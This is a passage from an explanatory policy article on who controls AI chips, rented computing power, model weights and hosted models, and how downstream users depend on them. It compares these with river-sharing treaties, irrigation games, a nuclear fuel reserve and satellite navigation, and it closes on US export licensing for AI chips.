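# Governing upstream control of AI computing power and model weights

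## Chips, rented computing power, model weights and hosted models: who holds them and who depends on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips. A few companies design and manufacture those chips, house them in data centres and use them to build the most capable models. Nearly everyone else buys or rents from these companies. A company or state that can supply chips, computing power or models, attach conditions to them or withhold them is an upstream party. The companies, institutions and states that rely on the supply are downstream users. Governing upstream control means settling when the upstream party may refuse, what it may ask for in return, and what the downstream user can do about a refusal. The instruments range from export licences and government orders to private contracts and terms of use. Much of the problem is international. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index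 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy the leading models is in the United States and China.

### One hospital, four kinds of access

A public hospital in a country that makes neither advanced chips nor leading models might own a server with eight AI chips, which it uses to sort incoming X-rays by urgency. To build a better X-ray program, its researchers may need far more chips for a few weeks than the hospital could afford to buy. They could instead rent time on machines in a cloud company's data centre abroad, an arrangement called remote access to computing power.

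The researchers use the rented machines to train an AI model, a program whose behaviour comes from a very long list of numbers called the model weights. During training, the computer repeatedly works through examples, measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, and makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error. Afterwards, anyone with the weights, the model's code and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it on a new X-ray is called inference.

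The hospital also uses two models that other people trained. One, which transcribes consultations, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights and run them. The hospital keeps a copy on its own disks. The other, which drafts letters to patients, is a closed-weight model, meaning that only the developer and a few chosen hosts hold the weights. The hospital sends text to this model over the network and receives an answer, an arrangement called hosted access.

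The four arrangements fail in different ways.

| Form of access | What the hospital physically holds | Who can stop it | How fast | What still works the day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | The chips and the software installed on them | The maker, or its government, can withhold new chips, repairs and updates, but cannot normally switch off installed ones | Months to years, as the equipment ages | Everything that ran the day before |
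| Rented chips | A contract, a login and any copies it keeps at home | The cloud company, or a government with authority over it | Minutes, technically; the contract may promise notice | Nothing on the rented machines; work copied home can move to other chips |
| Downloaded weights | A file | The developer can stop publishing new versions or dispute the licence, but cannot delete the file | No remote stop; the model slowly dates | The whole model, if the hospital has chips to run it |
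| Hosted model | Its own requests and the answers it saved | The developer, the cloud company that hosts the model, or a government with authority over either | Minutes to days | Only the saved answers |

The last row has a recent precedent. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a US government directive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, treats the withdrawal as proof that a state can revoke access to a model within days. The first row could change if regulators became able to restrict chips remotely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as an idea for research, not as a feature of chips on sale.

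An organisation can depend on several of these rows at once, and its arrangement is then only as secure as the weakest of them. If the hospital runs its downloaded transcription model on rented chips, the cloud company can stop the transcriptions as quickly as anything else it hosts. This is a practical worry because an open-weight model can be too large to run on an organisation's own chips. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips of 80 gigabytes each. A hospital with eight such chips could download the model but could not run it in that form. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep both the weights and the machines to run them.

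Training still takes far more hardware than running one copy of a model, which needs perhaps a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. But because millions of people send requests to the same model, most of the computing power devoted to AI goes into answering them. An upstream party can therefore restrain a downstream user by limiting either what it can build or how much it can run.

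### From the chip designer to the hospital

The supply chain begins with chip design. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest.

Nvidia designs its chips and has them made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The dominant foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. It took 72.5% of global contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to market-research figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) gives yearly shares of 64.4% for 2024 and 69.9% for 2025, so the concentration is growing. These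 percentages cover all contract-made chips, including cheap ones for televisions, and probably understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the more advanced production lines at about 90%, though that figure dates from 2020.

TSMC in turn prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that only ASML, a Dutch company, made these machines. Some engineers think older machines could also produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

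Most of the finished chips go to a few very large owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures use in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak output as a given mix of chips. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the computing power they used.

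An AI company can serve millions of customers while renting the computing power it runs on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main companies renting computing power to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google as the main ones renting it to Anthropic. Some of these providers also rent capacity themselves. Microsoft, for example, rents it from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers. Google is the most self-sufficient. It holds around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that consists of chips it designed itself. The other big owners rely mainly on Nvidia for chips, which relies on TSMC, which relies on ASML.

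The same is true of states. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the two countries that produce the leading models depend on foreign suppliers for advanced lithography and on Taiwan for fabrication.

Suppliers also depend on their customers, though to different degrees. Four or five customers have provided roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years, according to Epoch AI, so each of them can bargain in a way that a hospital cannot. Developers that rent computing power are in a weaker position than their size suggests, because most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta, for instance, use a good deal of it to choose which adverts and posts people see, so an owner that falls out with a developer has other uses for the chips.

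Many governments have concluded that they depend too much on foreign suppliers. CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries, plus the European Union, backing "sovereign AI" projects by the middle of 2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. Most of these projects do not remove the dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski report from the index that about 70% involve a foreign partner, and that four in five of those partners are American. A ministry that builds a national data centre to escape a foreign cloud company usually fills it with foreign chips. It then depends on others for chips (the first row of the table) instead of rented computing power (the second), which still has some value because installed chips keep running.

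### Why hardware is easier to control than weights

Sastry and colleagues make the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that computing hardware is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few firms, while data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack these properties. The argument has held up fairly well since 2024, but each property needs a qualification.

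Large AI installations are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe tens of thousands of chips drawing dozens of megawatts, in buildings the size of several football fields that need permits and power connections. The scale has grown since then, and OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts across all its computing capacity at the end of 2025. Yet an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal whether the machines inside are training a model or processing payrolls. Training would be even harder to spot if it became practical to spread it across many smaller sites. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and its ownership counts leave out smuggled chips. Governments have intelligence sources that Epoch AI lacks, so they can probably see somewhat more.

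Excludability means that a supplier can stop people from using what it supplies. Whoever houses a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and a chip running one customer's job cannot run another's at the same time. Published information is harder to withhold, as the US government found when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But the party that houses a chip is not always the one that made it. A cloud company can cut off the hospital for as long as the hospital rents from it, while Nvidia loses that power once it delivers a chip and can then only refuse the next order. This explains much of the difference between export controls and rules on rented computing power.

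Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent. Chip counts can still be imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind is as wide as 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other operations. A more serious problem is that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 8,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years. A fixed ceiling on chips would therefore become less restrictive over time, so it could delay a capability but would be unlikely to prevent it permanently.

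Fabrication and data-centre ownership have both become more concentrated since 2024. Whether chip design has too is harder to judge. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Epoch AI put Nvidia's share at just over 60%, but its total also counts Google's and Amazon's chips, which are of another type, so the difference between the two figures does not show a decline. The figures do show that some of Nvidia's largest customers have an alternative to its chips.

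The other half of the argument, that trained models are hard to control because people can copy them, needs the largest correction, because it holds only once the weights are public or stolen. The developer cannot call them back then. While it keeps the weights on its own machines and offers only hosted access, it can shut out a customer as completely as a cloud company can. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models "medium" for excludability, which averages these two very different situations. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) counts restricting access to an interface and withholding weights as instruments of governance on a level with written rules.

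As Sastry and colleagues concede, control of hardware is weakest over small deployments. If the hospital's transcription model is small enough to run on eight chips, any scheme designed to detect large data centres would miss it.

### Three relations behind one refusal

Suppose the model that drafts the hospital's letters stops working one morning. Any of three different decisions could have caused the outage, and the hospital would see the same error message in each case.

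The developer may have acted on its own, by closing the hospital's account for a breach of terms or dropping the product. It may also have run out of money, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider a real possibility for companies that spend so much more than they earn. These are all examples of a company's power over its customer. The hospital can complain, sue under the contract, or move to a competitor.

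Or the developer's government may have used its power over its own companies to order the developer to stop. The developer may be as unhappy as the hospital, since foreign customers bring in a growing part of its revenue. A contract is little help here, because a supplier that withdraws a service when the law requires it has not failed to perform. The supplier also cannot fix the problem, since only the government that gave the order can lift it.

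In the third case, the government is using the companies to put pressure on the hospital's country. Political scientists call this closing a chokepoint, and the state that does it often wants something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of the terms for access to American chips. A hospital has no standing in such a negotiation, so its country's foreign ministry has to conduct it.

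People often confuse the three, partly because a state that wants to put pressure on another state usually has to act through its own companies. A downstream user that confuses them will choose the wrong protection. Signing up with a second American developer protects the hospital from the first one's commercial decisions, but not from an order from Washington that covers both. To protect itself from such an order, the hospital needs a supplier under another government, or its own weights and chips.

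## Upstream control before AI: rivers, irrigation canals, nuclear fuel and satellite navigation

Upstream control is much older than AI. Farmers at the end of a canal depend on the farmers at its head, and countries without enrichment plants depend on foreign nuclear fuel. Governments and users have tried payments, treaties, shared rules, emergency stocks and rival systems to make such dependence tolerable. How well each has worked depends a good deal on whether one party's use of the resource leaves less for another, whether anyone can store it, how fast a supplier can cut it off, and who can measure the supply.

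### Two countries on one river

*Sharing a river* (Ambec and Sprumont, 2002) provides the standard economic model of the upstream position. Countries lie in a row along a river. Each values both water and money, and each can use all the water that reaches it or let some flow on. The paper examines how much water each country should use and who should pay whom.

Two countries are enough to show how it works. Suppose that ten units of water rise in the upstream country and none in the downstream one. The upstream country's benefit from using x units is 10x − x²/2, and the downstream country's benefit from using y units is 12y − y²/2, both measured in money. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The upstream country gains 9.5 from its first unit and only 0.5 from its tenth, and an eleventh would do it no good at all. (The original model assumed that more water always helps. Ambec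 and Ehlers (2006), in *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries*, extended it to countries that can have enough.)

With no deal, the upstream country uses all ten units and gets a benefit of 50, while the downstream country gets 0. The tenth unit adds only 0.5 upstream but would add 11.5 downstream. Sending water down the river raises the total benefit until the last drop is worth the same in both places, which happens when 10 − x = 12 − y. Since x + y = 10, the upstream country should use 4 units and the downstream country 6. Their benefits are then 32 and 54, for a total of 86 instead of 50.

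The upstream country has given up 18 to make this possible, and the downstream country has gained 54. Any payment between those two figures leaves both better off, so the model determines how to divide the water but not the price. If the downstream country can make a final offer, it will offer barely more than 18, and if the upstream country can, it will ask for almost 54.

Ambec and Sprumont narrow the range with two conditions. No country or group of countries should end up with less than it could get from the water it controls, and none should end up with more than it could get if the others did not exist. The upstream country could get 50 in either case, so it must end up with exactly 50, which requires a payment of 18. Ambec and Ehlers connect these conditions to rival legal doctrines. The first reflects absolute territorial sovereignty, which lets a state do as it likes with water on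 its territory, and the second reflects unlimited territorial integrity, which gives a state a right to the full flow from upstream. The payment of 18 is the only compromise between the doctrines in this model, but it gives the downstream country the whole gain from cooperating.

A payment that only just covers the upstream country's cost is also the one most likely to fail. *Fixed Water Sharing Agreements Sustainable to Drought* (Ambec, Dinar and McKinney, 2011) studies treaties that fix both the release and the payment before rainfall is known. Suppose the upstream country has promised to release six units and only eight arrive. It would gain 48 by keeping all eight and 18 by keeping the two left after the release, so it loses 30 by honoring the treaty. A payment of 18 doesn't cover that loss, so the country does better to break the treaty. At 36, the competitive market price in this example,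 it does better to comply as long as at least seven units arrive, and at 54, as long as at least six do. A downstream user that bargains the payment down to the supplier's bare cost will therefore probably lose its supply when the supplier runs short.

On real rivers, disputes usually arise from water shortages. Ambec and colleagues cite a count of 112 complaints between states about drought or flooding on shared rivers from 1950 to 2005, of which 106 concerned drought. During the 1998–2000 drought, Israel told Jordan that it could not deliver the full allocation promised in their 1994 treaty.

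The Syr Darya in Central Asia shows how wide the range of acceptable payments can be. Kyrgyzstan, upstream, wants to release water in winter to generate electricity. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, downstream, want it in summer for cotton and wheat. In 1998 Kyrgyzstan agreed to release 3.25 billion cubic metres in summer and to deliver some electricity, in return for coal, gas and power worth $70.5 million. Ambec and colleagues estimate that the release cost Kyrgyzstan about $33.3 million in lost hydropower and was worth $1,633 million to the other two countries. On those figures Kyrgyzstan captured about 2% of the gain, and less if part of the payment was for the electricity. The estimates rest on simplified benefit curves, but they would have to be very wrong for Kyrgyzstan to have driven a hard bargain. Control of the reservoir did little to raise the price, perhaps because Kyrgyzstan badly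 needed the fuel.

The model applies only partly to AI. Its upstream country wants the water for itself, whereas a chipmaker that turns away one customer can usually sell the chip to another, so the least it will accept is the other buyer's price. Model weights differ again because they can be copied, so supplying one user leaves no less for others. The model also assumes that money can make up for any loss. An upstream state that fears its supply will strengthen an enemy may value its own loss at more than the downstream state could pay, in which case no price would be acceptable to both.

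### The UN Watercourses Convention

International lawyers reached their own compromise between the two doctrines. According to *Theories of allocation*, from an online guide to the UN Watercourses Convention, customary law on shared rivers emerged only in the 1950s, and before that states asserted whichever absolute claim suited them. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, formally the Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses, in May 1997, with China, Türkiye and Burundi voting against.

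- *Equitable and reasonable use.* A state must use a shared river in a way that is fair to the others. It has to weigh factors such as climate, the number of people who depend on the water, existing uses and the availability of alternatives. The treaty contains no formula for weighing them, though states must pay special regard to vital human needs.
- *No significant harm.* A state must take all appropriate measures to avoid significant harm to its neighbours. If it causes such harm anyway, it must consult them about reducing it and, where appropriate, about compensation. This is a duty of care, so a careful state may have complied even when its neighbour suffers.
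- *Prior notification.* Before building a dam or another project that may seriously affect its neighbours, a state must tell them and hand over the technical data. They have six months to reply, which they can extend by six more in difficult cases. If they object, the two sides negotiate, and the neighbours can ask for a further pause of six months. After that the builder may go ahead. A state can skip the wait if a project is of the utmost urgency for public health or safety.

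Notification therefore buys a downstream state up to eighteen months and a good deal of information, but no veto.

The treaty needed 35 members to take effect and reached that number only in 2014. The Dutch government's treaty database now lists 43, the latest being Malawi in August 2026 (Verdragenbank, *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*). Paraguay, Venezuela and Yemen have signed but not ratified the treaty, which obliges them only not to defeat its purpose (International Water Law Project, *Status of the Watercourses Convention*, 2020).

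Many important upstream states have not joined, including several that would give up the most by joining. China is not a member, although Vietnam, downstream on the Mekong, is. Türkiye has stayed out, while Iraq and Syria, downstream on the Tigris and Euphrates, are members. On the Syr Darya, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan have joined but Kyrgyzstan, upstream of both, has not. There are exceptions to this pattern. Germany and Spain joined although they are upstream of the Netherlands and Portugal, and Egypt has not joined although it is at the downstream end of the Nile.

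The treaty's enforcement is also fairly weak. One member can insist on a fact-finding commission, but the commission's report does not bind anyone. A case reaches the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal only if both sides consent. Botswana, Hungary, Montenegro and the Netherlands have consented in advance to one or both, while Vietnam has reserved the right to choose, according to Verdragenbank. When Malawi joined, it declared that the treaty's duties do not diminish its sovereignty over Lake Malawi.

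The Convention has some force beyond its members. AWARD's *UN Convention on Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses (1997)* (2026), a South African catalogue entry, describes it as largely a codification of customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign. The International Court of Justice cited the Convention in September 1997, when hardly any state had joined, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Downstream governments can therefore use it as an argument in negotiation, but they have little means of making an unwilling neighbour comply.

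### A canal that the downstream farmers help to maintain

A farmer at the head of a canal can take all the water, just as an upstream country can on a river. But canals silt up and banks collapse, and that farmer usually cannot maintain the canal alone. If the farmers further down get an unfair share, they can refuse to help with repairs.

*Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons* (Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas, 2011) reports tests of how people behave in this position, using laboratory games at Arizona State University and field games in villages in Thailand and Colombia. *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012) describes the field version in detail. Five players, A to E, each receive ten tokens at the start of a round. Each decides privately how many to invest in the shared canal and keeps the rest. The total invested determines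 how much water the canal carries: none for 10 tokens or fewer, 20 units for 16 to 20 tokens, 60 units for 26 to 30, and 100 units for 46 or more. Player A then takes any amount of the water, B takes from what is left, and so on down to E. A unit of water is worth as much as a token kept.

If all five players were purely selfish, A would take all the water. The others would foresee this and invest nothing, and the group would earn 50 tokens a round. With full cooperation it could earn 104, for example by investing 41 tokens to produce 95 units of water and keeping the other 9 tokens.

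The researchers ran the game with 120 villagers and 40 university students. The players could not talk to each other and learned only group totals. They also did not know in advance how many rounds they would play, according to Cardenas, Janssen and Bousquet in *Dynamics of Rules and Resources*. Average earnings ranged from 11.4 tokens per person per round in a Colombian forestry village to 17.0 in a Thai irrigation village. The average across all eight sites was about 14 per person, or 70 per group. People therefore earned much more than predicted for selfish players, but still well below the maximum possible.

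The upstream players took more than an equal share, but usually left enough to keep the others investing. Janssen and colleagues compare them to the economist Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit", a ruler who taxes people moderately so that there will be something to tax next year. When the upstream players took too much, the downstream players cut their investment in the next round. Less water then flowed, and the division became even more unequal.

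After ten rounds, each group voted on a new rule for taking water: a random order each round, a rotating order, or a quota of 20% each. Under the quota, an inspector appeared when someone rolled a six, and anyone caught over it had to return the excess and pay six more units. Most groups chose rotation, which looked fair but made their results worse. It seems to have weakened the reason to contribute, since players invested when their turn to go first was near, took most of the water when that turn came, and held back otherwise. None of the rules raised total earnings, although they did make earnings more equal.

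The games were short, with stakes of one or two days' wages, so the numbers mean little outside them. It is more useful to know that the upstream players showed restraint because they needed the others' tokens. Nvidia's largest customers have similar leverage over it, but a hospital that rents a few chips does not have it over its supplier, which would lose very little if the hospital withdrew in protest.

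### What long-lived irrigation systems have in common

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, looked at the same problem in systems that had lasted for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared irrigation networks, fisheries, pastures and forests that their users managed themselves, and drew out eight design principles that the durable ones tended to share. Of the eight, as Garrido-Merchán restates them, these bear most directly on unequal positions:

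- Rules on who may take how much fit local conditions and match what each user contributes.
- Most of the people affected by a rule can take part in changing it.
- The monitors are the users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.

The others call for clear boundaries around the resource and its users, a government that lets users organise, and several layers of organisation in large systems.

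Some of Ostrom's cases go further and change who is upstream. In the *zanjeras*, irrigation societies in the northern Philippines, each member farms plots in several sections of the system, some near the head and some near the tail, so no member is only upstream. The societies also pay their officers with the use of plots at the tail end, so the officers are the first to go short if water fails to arrive. In the old irrigated districts around Valencia in Spain, farmers take water in turn. The next farmer waits at the ditch and watches for when the current user should stop, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort.

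These communities had advantages that international suppliers and their customers usually lack. Their members were neighbours, knew one another for life and could see the water. Ostrom also selected systems that had survived. Her principles describe patterns in those cases, and nobody had tested them by applying them. They are perhaps best read as a checklist for arrangements between unequal parties. An export licence that one government writes, monitors, enforces and can revoke on its own would not meet most of them, though it might have other merits.

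### A reserve of nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, in which the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235 has been raised from 0.7% to between 3% and 5%. A handful of companies in Russia, Europe and China do nearly all the enriching. Customers worry that a supplier's government will cut them off for political reasons. Iran paid for a stake in a French-based enrichment consortium in the 1970s and never received its fuel after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason to enrich at home. Suppliers worry about other countries building enrichment plants, because the machines that make fuel for power stations can also make material for a bomb.

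In principle, a guaranteed reserve addresses both worries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, approved one in 2010. It opened a store at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan in 2017 and filled it in late 2019. The store holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one full load of a typical large reactor. Donors including the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates and a private foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett gave about $150 million to set it up.

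The IAEA's board set the conditions for buying from the reserve in advance. A state can buy if an exceptional event has interrupted its supply and it cannot obtain fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which opens all its declared nuclear material to inspection. The IAEA must have found no diversion of that material in its latest report, and no question about the state's compliance may be pending before the board. The state pays the market price up front, and it may not enrich the material further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. It does not have to give up its right to build an enrichment plant.

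If a state meets the criteria, the IAEA's director general can release the fuel without a board vote on its request. This is the arrangement's most valuable feature, because a vote would bring back the politics that the state is trying to escape. Some politics remains, since the board decides whether to open a question about a state's compliance.

The reserve also covers only one stage of the fuel supply chain. It holds uranium as a chemical compound, which another company must still make into fuel assemblies for a particular type of reactor. Kazakhstan has no access to the open sea, so deliveries must cross a neighbour's territory, and the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. No state is known to have drawn on the stock so far, so nobody has seen the release procedure work under pressure. The lack of withdrawals may mean that the commercial market works well, or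 that the reserve deters cut-offs.

Ninety tonnes can still make a real difference because a reactor uses fuel slowly. Operators typically refuel every one to two years and often hold spare fuel, so a country that loses its supplier has months to apply, pay and arrange manufacture. A user who loses a service that must arrive continuously does not have that time.

### GPS and the European alternative

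The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of satellites that broadcast time signals. A receiver compares the signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position. Any number of people can use the signals at once, for free, without weakening them for others. Because receivers don't send anything back, the operator has no list of civilian users and cannot cut off a particular one.

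The operator of a satellite navigation system can, however, make the service worse for all its users. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, which could put positions off by as much as 100 metres, while its own forces used an accurate, encrypted signal. When President Clinton ended this practice, he noted that the US military had shown it could deny the signal over a chosen region instead.

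European governments thus depended on a free and reliable service that a foreign military could withdraw in a crisis. The European Union cited this risk as one reason for building its own system, Galileo, under civilian control. It also wanted the technology and the jobs. The United States objected at first. In December 2001 its deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, warned European defence ministers in a letter that Galileo's planned signals could interfere with military uses of GPS. The two sides settled the matter in 2004, when Europe agreed to adjust its signals and both agreed to make their civilian services compatible.

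Europe built Galileo for its independence, at a cost of around €10 billion. The system offered its first services in December 2016, about seventeen years after the European Commission proposed it. Thanks to the compatibility agreement, an ordinary phone now uses both Galileo and GPS. This had an unexpected benefit in July 2019, when a fault on the ground took Galileo's navigation service down for nearly a week. Most users noticed nothing, because their receivers carried on with GPS.

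Building an alternative also creates a new upstream party. As a member of the European Union, Britain helped pay for and develop Galileo's encrypted signal for governments. When Britain left, the EU excluded it from the security work on that signal. The British government spent two years studying a satellite system of its own, then dropped the plan in 2020.

### States at the hub of a network

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman generalised from such cases in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. The companies that run the hubs build them for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

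SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system most banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records. It could do this because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012, after pressure from the US Congress and then a European regulation, SWIFT disconnected Iran's sanctioned banks. It reconnected many of them after the 2015 nuclear agreement, then cut them off again in 2018 under American pressure, although European governments wanted to preserve the agreement.

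A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies capable of using that authority. Farrell and Newman argued in 2019 that the United States could watch much of the internet's traffic but lacked the domestic institutions to use the internet as a chokepoint. Export law now appears to fill that gap for hosted models. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in response to an order that, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, concerned only foreign persons. The company could not quickly tell its foreign users from its domestic ones.

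Critics object that this kind of coercion drives users away. Each time a state uses a hub as a weapon, others have more reason to build an alternative, and the hub loses the traffic that made it powerful. Farrell and Newman accept that targets will try to bypass the hub. Russia and China have both built their own payment-messaging systems since 2014, and Galileo shows that the possibility of being denied access can be enough reason to build an alternative.

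Leaving is slow and often fails, though. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to let European firms trade with Iran through channels not exposed to American sanctions. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. European banks and exporters had too much business in the United States to risk using it. Galileo succeeded because a rich group of states funded it for two decades and because its users lost nothing by adding a second signal. The objection therefore seems right over ten or twenty years but fairly weak over two or three. An upstream state that cares mainly about the next few years may accept losing users later.

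### The physical cases and AI compared

The table compares the AI resources with the older cases on the four properties that decided much of what happened in those cases. Chips resemble enriched uranium in that a buyer can stockpile either one. Uranium is easier to account for because inspectors can weigh it, whereas counting chips doesn't show how they are used.

Downloaded weights have no close match among the physical cases. As with the GPS signal, one person's use takes nothing from another's, but users can store the weights and nobody can switch them off. Garrido-Merchán, following later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, points out that hosting and documenting a shared file take labour and machines, even though copying the file does not diminish it.

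Hosted access to an AI model is most like water from an irrigation canal, because someone else controls the supply and the user can store very little. However, a farmer at the far end of a canal can walk up to the gate and inspect it, while the user of a hosted model cannot see how the provider controls access. The provider can also record every request the user makes.

| Resource | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the user store it? | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can both sides measure it? |
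|---|---|---|---|---|
| River water | Yes | Partly, behind dams | Future flow only | Largely; gauges work on both sides of a border |
| Canal water | Yes | Very little | Yes, by closing a gate | Yes, where farmers can see the ditch |
| Enriched uranium | Yes | Yes, for years | Future deliveries only | Yes, by weighing and inspection |
| GPS signal | No | No | Yes, for everyone or across a region, but not for one civilian user | Both can measure the signal; the operator cannot see who receives it |
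| AI chips | Yes | Yes, though they age | Future deliveries, repairs and updates | Both can count them at delivery; the supplier cannot easily see where they go next or what they run |
| Downloaded model weights | No | Yes, indefinitely | No | The user can check that the file is complete; the developer cannot see copies or uses |
| Hosted access to a model | Only when the provider's chips are busy | No, apart from saved answers | Yes, within minutes to days | The provider sees every request; the user cannot easily confirm which model answered |

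## Export licences for AI chips

A supplier loses most of its control over a chip once the buyer has installed it, so the United States focuses on regulating the sale. It requires an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item abroad, transfer it to someone else there or release it to a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences.

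### A server for a hospital in Malaysia

Suppose a public hospital in Malaysia ordered a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips in December 2026. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a manufacturer there could build the server and ship it straight to Malaysia, but American law would still apply under the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* contains a version for AI chips with two tests, one for the product and one for its destination. A chip meets the product test if it is made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that relies on equipment derived from such technology. Nearly all advanced chips meet this test, because chip designers use American software and foundries use American machines. The destination test now covers the whole world, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues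 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The supplier next classifies the goods. The US control list has an entry for advanced chips, 3A090, and another for computers that contain them, 4A090. A chip falls into the strictest part of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Whether a supplier needs a licence also depends on the destination and the buyer. Suppliers need one to ship these chips to about 45 countries, whoever the buyer is, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Malaysia has been one of them since 19 November 2026. Elsewhere, suppliers need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. This test dates from November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip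 License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A supplier could therefore sell the server to a German-owned hospital in Munich without a licence, but would need one to sell it to a Chinese-owned hospital in the same city.

The supplier also has to consider what the chips will be used for. Separate rules restrict military uses and some supercomputers. Since November 2026, they have also restricted data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. None of these rules restricts using chips to sort X-rays.

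BIS and other government departments then review the application. They may start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or no presumption ("case-by-case review" in the rules). They can attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on who may use the machines.

Some duties continue after delivery. If the hospital sold the server to a clinic in the same city, that would be an in-country transfer, and shipping it to Vietnam would be a re-export. Either could need its own licence. A change of use can also count as a transfer, even if the server doesn't move. Suppliers that ship without a licence, say to Germany, must now warn the recipient about this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

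The table shows how the main rules treat the same eight chips in different hands, assuming the intended use raises no separate problem.

| Destination | Buyer | Does the supplier need a licence? | Starting point for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | German-owned hospital | No | None |
| Germany | Hospital with a Chinese parent company | Yes | Denial |
| Malaysia | Malaysian public hospital | Yes | Case by case |
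| Malaysia | Company with its headquarters in the US | No, but the supplier must report to BIS every month | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Most buyers | Yes | Approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Buyer and users all on an approved list | No | None |
| China | Chinese company | Yes | Case by case if the shipment leaves from the US and meets the 2026 conditions; otherwise denial |

### How regulators measure a chip

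TPP is a measure of peak arithmetic speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

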